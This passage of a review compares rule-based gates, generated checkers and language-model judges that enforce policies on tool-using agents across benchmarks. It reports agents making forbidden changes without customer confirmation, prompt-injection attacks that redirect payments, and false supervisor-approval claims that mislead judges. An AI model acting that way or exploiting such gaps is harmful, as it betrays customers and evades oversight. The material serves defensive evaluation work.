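Some of the model's mistakes were basic, such as deciding in four cases that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. The audit therefore neither shows that the reference rules are unreliable nor independently confirms them. The main support for the result is that both conditions were scored with the same rules and the reduction was large under both readings of the confirmation clause.

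Although there were only three missed violations, they mattered because they involved the two retail clauses on refunds and exchanges, which the reference rules hadn't covered properly. When the researchers added reference rules for both clauses, the measured violation rate rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate. With the gate, it rose from 3.3% to 6.9% because the gate had no rule for either clause.

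The sample included only 50 retail changes that had passed the original reference rules, so the rules may have other gaps. When given the full policy, the language model also flagged 14 changes under clauses that the reference rules leave out. The 2.6% and 6.9% violation rates therefore cover only the clauses encoded in those rules.

#### Why fewer changes complicate the airline result

A gate can lower the violation rate by stopping the agent from doing much. In the airline domain, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate on. NOMOS refused 226 attempts there, most because the customer hadn't confirmed.

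One way to examine this is to count the changes that broke no encoded rule. These numbers follow from the published totals and rates:

| Changes without a violation | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, each change needs its own "yes" | 119 | 113 |
| Airline, one "yes" can cover several changes | 223 | 113 |
| Retail, each change needs its own "yes" | 423 | 542 |
| Retail, one "yes" can cover several changes | 528 | 551 |

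Almost everything the airline gate removed was a violation under the strict reading, but the number of legitimate changes fell by about half under the permissive one. An operator therefore has to decide what its confirmation rule means before it can tell whether this gate is accurate or too restrictive. The retail result doesn't have this problem, because the number of legitimate changes rose under both readings.

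### Whether the agent still completes its tasks

Task success gives a partial check on wrong refusals. τ²-bench reports it as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of *k* independent attempts. If an agent makes *n* attempts and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For example, with three successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 3/5 = 60% and pass^2 is 3/10 = 30%. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

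| | Gate off | Gate on | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | −1.2 to +18.0 points |
| Airline, pass^3 | 23.0% | 37.0% | +2.6 to +25.4 points |
| Airline, pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | −2.0 to +26.0 points |
| Retail, pass^1 | 52.4% | 50.2% | −7.9 to +3.5 points |
| Retail, pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% | −9.6 to +6.1 points |

The airline agent probably became more reliable, and the retail agent did about as well as before. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmark scores each domain. A forbidden airline change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so preventing it can allow the task to succeed. In retail, 52 of the 239 attempts that the benchmark counted as successful without the gate contained a violation.

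The share of airline attempts that succeeded without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. Under the permissive reading of confirmation, it still rose by 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

But an agent can pass many airline tasks without changing anything. Kang and colleagues classify 24 of the 50 as tasks in which the agent should refuse. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the gate raised its success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, yet the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. Most of its successes must therefore have come from conversations in which it changed nothing. Changing nothing may be right for those tasks, but these successes are weak evidence that the gate allows legitimate changes.

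#### Separating changes from refusals

It's more informative to report the two kinds of task separately. Kang and colleagues did this when they tested Python guards from ToolGuard. GPT 5.4 wrote the guards from a mapping of policies to tools that people had curated. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts:

| Agent | Refusal tasks (of 24), no guard | With ToolGuard | Change tasks (of 26), no guard | With ToolGuard |
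|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 6 | 3 |

The guards helped every agent refuse more reliably, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed eight fewer of the tasks that required a change. It already refused correctly in almost every case, so the guards could do little to improve its refusals but could disrupt much of what it already did well. A checker that helps one agent can therefore harm a better one. People produced the mapping, so errors in an automatic mapping can't explain the result.

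### Legitimate actions that the checkers refused

Measuring wrong refusals directly is harder because someone has to judge each refused call. Yu and colleagues first compared NOMOS with their reference rules on the recorded conversations without a gate:

| Domain | Calls NOMOS refused | Of these, calls the reference rules also refused | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 228 | 228 | 100% | 97% |
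| Retail | 159 | 153 | 96% | 81% |

The perfect precision in the airline domain is misleading, because both sets of rules wrongly block cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets. In the successful conversations, NOMOS's basic economy rule refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of those calls were legitimate. A language model objected to the other 11 for reasons the gate doesn't check, such as how the agent had presented the price difference. Even if those 11 refusals were correct, the gate's message would have given the wrong reason. After reading it, an agent might tell the customer that an upgrade was impossible, when it only needed to state the price properly.

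Fourteen of the 15 refusals came from a single task. The error rate is small when averaged over all airline calls, but the gate would wrongly refuse a passenger who wants this kind of upgrade every time. Developers should report wrong refusals for each rule and type of request, as well as overall. The mistake also slightly inflates the violation rate measured without the gate, because the reference rules count ten such cabin changes as violations. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 66.3% to 63.5%.

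#### A repair that blocked most of the work

The largest loss occurred in AgentDojo's Slack suite. As with AgentDojo's email tool, the compiler had attached a rule about the `recipient` argument to tools without that argument, so the rule never blocked posting in channels or managing members.

An automatic repair replaced the condition with a broader one, which checks whether the user named the channel, person or other target of the action. The rule then worked as a restriction, but with no attack present, the agent completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. Without any gate, it completed 90.5%.

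The cause is the kind of work people do in Slack. A user might ask the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading messages, and the rule blocks the agent from opening it because the user didn't name it. The rule can't distinguish this link from one that an attacker planted.

The cost was much lower where users usually name the target themselves:

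| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary tasks completed, gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in the travel and banking suites could be due to chance, but those in the other two suites are too large. The gate stopped nearly all attacks across the four suites. Whether that justifies the losses depends on the application, but few companies would keep a messaging assistant that failed six out of seven tasks.

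#### Estimating wrong refusals without labels

A developer without labelled actions can still notice when a checker refuses suspiciously often. *Think Before You Act* describes two filters of this kind for JevAct. The system drops any question that flags more than 10% of a tool's calls during development, which removed 17 questions for the airline and 5 for telecom. The researchers also switched off a check on when the airline agent may hand a customer over to a person, because it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that otherwise succeeded.

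The second decision has better support because it uses evidence about the outcome. The 10% limit is suitable only if violations are rare, and they often aren't. Without a gate, two-thirds of the changes in Yu and colleagues' airline conversations broke an encoded rule, mostly the one on confirmation. An accurate question about confirmation could therefore exceed the limit, and the filter would remove the check that the agent needed most. It would be safer to have a person read a sample of the flagged calls before dropping a question.

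### Building tests that a list of tools can't pass

All of these measurements depend on which violations the test contains. If every violation used a forbidden tool, a checker could get perfect recall by comparing the tool's name with a list. That checker might still approve a transfer of any amount, because the transfer tool is permitted.

*AgentPolicyForge* avoids this by building tests in which every violating call uses a permitted tool. In its formal definition, a policy specifies permitted tools, permitted resources and conditions on the call. A call *c* violates the policy if at least one of these holds:

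- V₀: the tool isn't permitted.
- V₁: a condition that applies to the call isn't met.
- V₂: the call accesses a resource outside the permitted set.

The test set, PolicyGym, includes only V₁ and V₂. A program that checks only the tool's name would accept every violation in the set, so its recall would be 0%.

#### From a template to a labelled call

A simple case starts with the template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]":

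1. A program fills in the template with a tool, an argument and a limit, for example to forbid transfers of more than $500. It also prepares code that compares the amount with the limit.
2. It creates a plan for a call that breaks the rule or one that satisfies it.
3. A language model turns the plan into a request from a user.
4. Another language model, which doesn't see the policy, reads the request and proposes a call.
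5. A program executes the call in a fresh copy of the environment and records the result.
6. The code from the first step and a language model each judge whether the call broke the rule. The case enters the test set only if the code reaches a definite verdict and a person approves the model's label.

Each label describes the agent's proposed call rather than the user's request. If a user asks for a transfer of $800, which is over the limit, but the agent proposes only $400, the call complies. Labelling it a violation because of the request would penalize a checker for correctly accepting it.

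The policies fall into ten families and include limits on amounts, forbidden hours, limits on backdating, restrictions to a user's own records, and fields that the agent may not fill in. The final tests contain 1,070 episodes from 187 scenarios and 304 from 67 less familiar scenarios, with equal numbers of compliant and violating episodes. In a blind review of 100 episodes, a person agreed with the existing labels on 98.

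#### What these tests leave out

PolicyGym's construction favors rules that code can decide from a single call, so it can't show how well a checker handles a rule about what the customer said or one that depends on a sequence of actions. Some of the rules are also simpler than their names suggest. For example, "dual approval" checks only that a large transaction has something in its approval field, not that two people approved it.

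Python checkers also have an unfair advantage on this test, because a checker may contain the same comparison that helped select the test cases, and would then match it by construction. The test is more useful for finding errors in generated code, such as a checker that reads the wrong argument, than for proving that a policy is easy to enforce.

The labels are less certain outside the reviewed test set. In the training and development data, the code and the language model both reached a verdict on 3,036 records and disagreed on 191 of them. In 180 of these, the code found a violation and the model didn't. The researchers haven't settled every disagreement, so a checker's measured error rate could shift by several percentage points depending on which labels a developer used.

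#### Choosing between the two errors

Because the guard in *AgentPolicyForge* can flag a call without blocking it, the same predictions allow a comparison of two thresholds. These are the results for the larger test set:

| When the guard prevents a call | Violating episodes with a missed violation | Compliant episodes with a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the highest level of concern | 8.2% | 7.5% |
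| Whenever it flags the call | 3.0% | 12.5% |

The stricter threshold prevents about 28 more violating episodes out of 535 and interrupts about 27 more compliant ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm from each error. If a missed violation costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal costs $10 of staff time, the stricter setting is clearly better in a test with equal numbers of violating and compliant episodes. If only one episode in 1,000 contained a violation, the stricter setting would prevent about $52 of losses per 1,000 episodes and cost about $500 in staff time.

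## Choosing between generated checkers, hand-written rules and a model as judge

The main alternatives to generated checkers are hand-written rules and a second language model that judges each action when the agent proposes it. Hand-written rules are the natural baseline, since a generated checker is supposed to save the work of writing them.

### What four hand-written gates achieved

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline domain of τ²-bench. They check whether the policy allows a cancellation, whether baggage charges are correct, whether the agent is changing the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before editing it. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

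| Agent | Without gates | With gates | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 attempts per task | 29.6% | 42.0% | +4.0 to +21.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | +4.1 to +21.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, 5 attempts per task | 61.2% | 71.6% | +0.4 to +20.8 points |

The result for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, is solid because the second run reproduced it almost exactly. The gates also made this agent more consistent, raising the probability that it would succeed in all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker, since its interval nearly includes zero and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment.

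The gates helped most clearly in the task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents succeeded in all 16 attempts with gates and in at most one of 16 without them. But a correct rejection doesn't guarantee success. In another task, the gate kept rejecting GPT-4o-mini's actions, and the model failed all five attempts without finding a permitted alternative.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on a single set of 50 tasks, so the gates might do worse on other tasks. They also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's prompt would work as well.

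#### How precise each gate was

To find wrong refusals, Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. A rejection counted as correct if the solution didn't contain the call. They audited five gates, including one for basic economy tickets that they left out of the main experiment. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one gate and kept the other four:

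| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

A person wrote the baggage gate from the same policy as the cancellation gate, yet 40 of its 42 rejections were wrong. These errors were hard to see in the overall result because the cancellation gate produced most of the improvement. Removing any other gate raised success, even the passenger gate, which was always right. These effects are small and have no published intervals, so some may be due to chance, but they are still a good reason to evaluate each rule separately.

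The audit may overstate precision. A reference solution leaves out permitted actions that the customer didn't need, so a gate that blocked one of them would be scored as correct.

Developers can catch a faulty gate like the baggage one before deployment by running it on the reference solutions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports this test on another rule-based gate in the airline domain. The gate rejected none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions. With so few changes, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 6%, but a gate that blocks most correct baggage updates would fail the test immediately.

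### Where gates add little

A gate can affect an attempt only if it rejects something. Reddy and colleagues therefore break the overall gain into two factors:

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate rejects a call × gain on those tasks

In the airline domain, gates rejected calls in 26 of the 50 tasks (52%), and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. That accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall. The rest came from tasks where no gate rejected anything, and could be due to chance.

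The gain disappears if either factor is close to zero. In retail, a rejection gains little because the tools already enforce many conditions. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them. The difference could be chance, and the coding mistake in one gate largely explains it. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, the other factor was zero. A gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions rejected nothing in 200 test cases, because the agent's mistakes were mostly valid calls in the wrong order.

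The same formula explains why a demonstration on selected tasks can mislead. On eight airline tasks the researchers chose for their many violations, the gates raised success by 30 points, more than twice the gain on the full benchmark.

An operator can estimate the first factor by running the rules on past conversations. Rules that reject almost nothing won't noticeably improve task success, although a rule against a rare but serious mistake may still be worthwhile.

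### Generated rules in the same gate

Yu and colleagues compared rules from three sources by running them in the same NOMOS gate, with the same airline agent:

| Source of the rules | Rules enforced | Preparation | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model with 26 billion parameters | 10 | 40 model calls on their own hardware | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Written by hand | 16 | An engineer's time | 42.8% | 28.0% |
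| Larger hosted model | 14 | 40 model calls for $1.02 | 46.4% | 30.0% |

At pass^1, the local model's rules scored 4.8 points higher than the hand-written rules (interval 0.4 to 9.6) and 1.2 points higher than the larger model's rules (interval −4.8 to +7.6). Only the first difference was statistically significant, and none of the differences at pass^5 were. One barely significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence, and Yu and colleagues don't rely on it.

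With 50 tasks, the intervals extend roughly 5 points in each direction at pass^1 and 10 at pass^5. The experiment could easily miss a real difference of several points, so it doesn't show that the three sources are equally good. Halving the intervals would take about four times as many tasks. Repeating the same 50 tasks more often would help less, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark includes.

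The comparison also covers only task success, because Yu and colleagues use the hand-written rules to count violations. A smaller set of rules might let an agent complete more tasks just because it blocks the agent less often. Comparing how well the three sets prevent violations would require an independent set of rules.

The low preparation cost in the table also leaves out NOMOS's vocabulary of conditions, which a person wrote in advance.

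#### Rules from a policy or from each request

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, a system in which a language model generates permissions from the user's request. They compared it with NOMOS's fixed rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Guard | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent occurred when a user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A permission based on that request couldn't specify the right recipient, so it allowed payment to the attacker's account. NOMOS's rule came from a written policy and applied however the user phrased the request. The difference in results on ordinary tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 16 of them.

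### What generated rules get wrong in AgentSpec

In NOMOS, the model chooses from prepared conditions. *AgentSpec* tests a harder task, in which OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, writes both the rules and the Python functions behind them. These are the results for hand-written and generated rules:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Generated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs Python code | Flagged over 90% of risky programs | Stopped 87.26% of risky cases |
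| Controls a household robot | Prevented every hazardous task | Stopped 95.56% of risky cases |
| Drives a car in simulation | Prevented violations in 8 of 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the researchers gave o1 a tenth of the code and robot cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two labels are probably swapped. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. That share equals 215 of the 225 risky cases left for testing. The researchers calculated the 70.96% using the benchmark's safe tasks, which are needed to measure precision but not recall.

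If the labels are swapped, the rules caught nearly every hazard, but about 29% of their refusals were wrong. A developer would then need to loosen the rules, whereas the published labels suggest adding more.

In the paper, o1 turned the requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The hand-written rule checks what the robot is pouring onto, and this one rule stopped 96 risky cases. The rule o1 wrote about lighted candles was too permissive because it didn't check whether the robot was holding one.

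In the driving tests, o1 wrote a rule that limited speed in rain and fog only in the fast lane. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five meters. The hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Passengers would notice this difference, but a count of prevented collisions would not show it.

Some of these errors came from the requirement itself. The sentence about pouring is ambiguous, and a person who knew nothing about the robot's job might also have banned pouring. The hand-written rules weren't precise either. They flagged 333 of the code agent's programs, and the researchers read these and judged 58 harmless. With its hand-written rules, the robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%.

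### Generated guards and predefined checks in a negotiation

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It tests OCL, a system that checks an agent's actions in business transactions, alongside ToolGuard in 50 simulated negotiations. In each one, a buyer tried to make the selling agent break a rule, for example by revealing payment details or accepting a price below the minimum.

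OCL used five predefined checks, and ToolGuard generated its guards from the same rules. After a rejection, OCL's program substituted an acceptable action, such as offering the minimum price. With ToolGuard, the selling agent got one chance to revise its proposal.

| | OCL | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Initial proposals rejected | 75 of 163 (46%) | 120 of 174 (69%) |
| Rejections followed by an accepted replacement | 75 of 75 | 74 of 120 |
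| Negotiations with an executed violation | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Deals without a violation | 44 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The two-deal difference between OCL and ToolGuard could easily be due to chance. OCL reached 47 valid deals in another run with the same 50 buyer profiles, so its own results varied by more than two deals.

The generated guards rejected a larger share of proposals, which suggests they may have been stricter. But the negotiations diverged after the first rejection, so the two systems weren't judging the same proposals. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many rejections were wrong. Running both sets of checks over the same recorded proposals and having a person review the disagreements would show which set is stricter and which is right when they disagree.

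The absence of violations is also less informative than it seems, because the evaluation tested for the same conditions that the checks enforce. One of these conditions forbids a list of terms, such as "credit card", so it would reject a seller's message that said "please don't send me your credit card number".

#### How guards came into use without passing their tests

In this study, ToolGuard's generated tests imported an exception in a way that didn't work with the rest of the code, so the guards couldn't pass them. ToolGuard's fallback still produced seven guards, which Shi and colleagues used in the experiment.

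When the researchers corrected the import in copies of the tests, 56 tests passed without any change to the guards, so the guards were probably sound by ToolGuard's own standard. But the same fallback could have let a faulty guard through, and an operator who assumed that every generated guard had passed its tests would have been wrong. If a tool executes forbidden calls, the build should stop when the tests fail or can't run.

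### A language model as judge

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard uses a language model to judge every call that would change a booking. (A different 2026 paper on preventing data leaks uses the same name.) The judge reads the policy, a checklist and the conversation, then accepts the call or explains what the agent still has to do. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard's Python guards on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts:

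| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 22 | 30 |

PolicyGuard performed best with every agent and avoided ToolGuard's main problem, blocking legitimate changes. ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. With PolicyGuard, agents completed at least as many tasks that required a change as they did without any guard.

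The judge was always the same model as the agent, so a stronger model wasn't correcting a weaker one. A separate judge also seems to do better than self-review. GPT 5.4 completed 25 tasks when it reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, and 29 when a separate judge reviewed them. The difference is small, and the comparison covers only one agent.

#### Why the conversation matters

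Much of the judge's advantage probably comes from the information it receives. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the input of a judge that used only the written policy, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. It had succeeded in 26% of them when the judge could read the conversation.

They also show mathematically why a checker that sees only the call has a limit. Let p be the probability that a call is compliant, given the call and everything that happened before it. If the checker estimates this probability from the call alone, its squared error increases on average by at least:

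E[Var(p | call)]

Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in two conversations, but the customer confirmed the booking in only one. The probability p that the call is allowed is 1 with confirmation and 0 without it. If both cases are equally common, the variance of p is 0.25. The best estimate from the call alone is 50%, and any fixed verdict will be wrong half the time. Adding code to the checker won't reduce this error unless the checker can also read the conversation.

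The ToolGuard guards in this experiment had no access to the conversation, although Zwerdling and colleagues' original design allowed it. The results therefore show a weakness of those particular guards more than of Python checkers in general. NOMOS, for example, uses an ordinary program to track whether the customer has confirmed a change.

The judge helped much less in other domains. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and judge, PolicyGuard raised the number of tasks completed in all four attempts from 68 to 69 of 114 in retail and from 22 to 23 of 114 in telecom.

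#### Time, cost and the choice of judge

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and compared it with NOMOS, whose gate can use the conversation. In this test, the judge had no clear advantage:

| | NOMOS gate | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Judge calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |

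Neither difference in success is significant, and the interval for the difference in pass^5 runs from 6 points in the gate's favor to 18 in the judge's. The judge made conversations 74% longer on average, while each of the gate's decisions took about three microseconds. Code isn't always this fast, because a checker may need to query a database. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, ToolGuard's guards made between 7 and 10 extra lookups per conversation in tasks that required a change.

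The quality of a judge also depends on its model. When Yu and colleagues used a local model as the judge, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, half the gate's result. Kang and colleagues found a smaller loss when they replaced GPT 5.4 with GPT 5.4-mini as the judge. The agent completed 26 tasks instead of 29, and each trial cost about 13% less. An operator that must keep customer data on its own hardware should therefore test the model it can run there.

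False statements in the conversation can also mislead a judge that reads it. On the 24 tasks that the agent should refuse, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard normally succeeded in all four attempts at every task. When users falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, it succeeded in all four attempts on 21 tasks, still more than the 18 it completed without a guard.

#### The same facts given to rules and to a model

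Comparisons between code and a judge often give them different information. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, avoid this by giving the same structured facts to three decision systems:

- A set of logic rules that derives a verdict from combinations of facts. One such rule might reject a tool that can both run shell commands and access the network.
- A Python program that uses risk scores, thresholds and hand-written checks.
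- An open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, with the policy in its prompt.

All three systems correctly decided whether to allow an agent's action in all 20 test cases. Some cases involved sequences of steps that looked harmless individually but not together, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the rules and the small test set together, so the perfect scores show that all three systems can implement this policy, but not how they would handle unfamiliar cases.

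A second test asked whether to admit a tool before any agent used it. It covered eight harmless tools and eight versions with hidden malicious behavior. Each cell shows how many malicious and harmless tools the system rejected:

| Evidence available | Logic rules | Python program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 malicious, 5 harmless | 5 malicious, 5 harmless | None |
| Description and observed behavior | 6 malicious, 0 harmless | 6 malicious, 0 harmless | 6 malicious, 0 harmless |
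| The above and source code | 7 malicious, 2 harmless | 8 malicious, 5 harmless | 7 malicious, 2 harmless |

The evidence available to the systems affected the results more than the form of the rules did. All three systems had the same results once they could use observed behavior. Source code exposed more malicious tools, but it also revealed powerful functions in legitimate administrative tools, which the Python program was especially likely to reject. With only 16 tools, the differences are too small to rank the methods.

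The language model used about 2,700 input tokens and 590 output tokens each time it judged an action. The logic rules used none, and a reviewer can trace each of their verdicts to the conditions that produced it.

### Combining the methods

Most written policies contain some conditions that code can check and others that require judgment. *PROBE* (2026) uses a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies, 16 of which code can check. The system also uses a language model for the other four, which cover whether the agent mentioned a premium option, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation, or revealed internal pricing.

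A reasonable design lets code decide whatever can be settled from the recorded facts and uses a model only for the rest. The model should be able to add a rejection but not cancel one from the code. In OCL, for example, a language model applies the learned rules, which can't relax the predefined constraints.

Shi and colleagues also show why each generated rule should earn its place. A language model proposed 26 families of rules after watching a deliberately vulnerable selling agent fail, and only three passed testing. Qwen-plus played the agent in these results:

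| Rules in use | Attacks with an executed violation | Ordinary negotiations with a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined constraints only | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| With the 3 tested rules | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| With one rule from all 26 families | 28.9% | 13.3% |

The three tested rules protected nearly as well as the full set. The difference in wrong refusals could be chance, because it varied a lot between repetitions. The tested rules also blocked some safe steps during attacks. All three concerned privacy, and every candidate rule for stopping buyers who tried to take over the agent's role failed the tests.

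When the policy changes, an engineer can edit one hand-written rule and leave the others alone. If a model regenerates all the checkers, it may also change those for policy sentences that stayed the same, so the developer should compare the two versions and replay both over recorded actions. A model used as judge needs only the new policy text, but the developer has to run it on test cases to see how its decisions will change.

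| | Generated checkers | Hand-written rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing cost | Often a few dozen model calls, plus human review and tests | An engineer's time for every rule, plus tests | A prompt and possibly a checklist, plus tests |
| Cost per action | Microseconds to milliseconds, plus any database lookups | The same | At least one model call for each action it judges |
| Auditability | People can read the rules and replay decisions, but nobody may have noticed what the model left out | People can read the rules and replay decisions, and the author can explain the intent | The model can give reasons, but its verdict may vary between runs or model versions |
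| Upkeep when the policy changes | Regenerate the rules, compare them with the old ones and test again | Find and edit the affected rules, then test again | Edit the policy text, then test again |
| Most suitable constraints | Large sets of rules about recorded facts, especially if they change often | A few high-stakes rules about recorded facts | Conditions that depend on what someone meant in a conversation |
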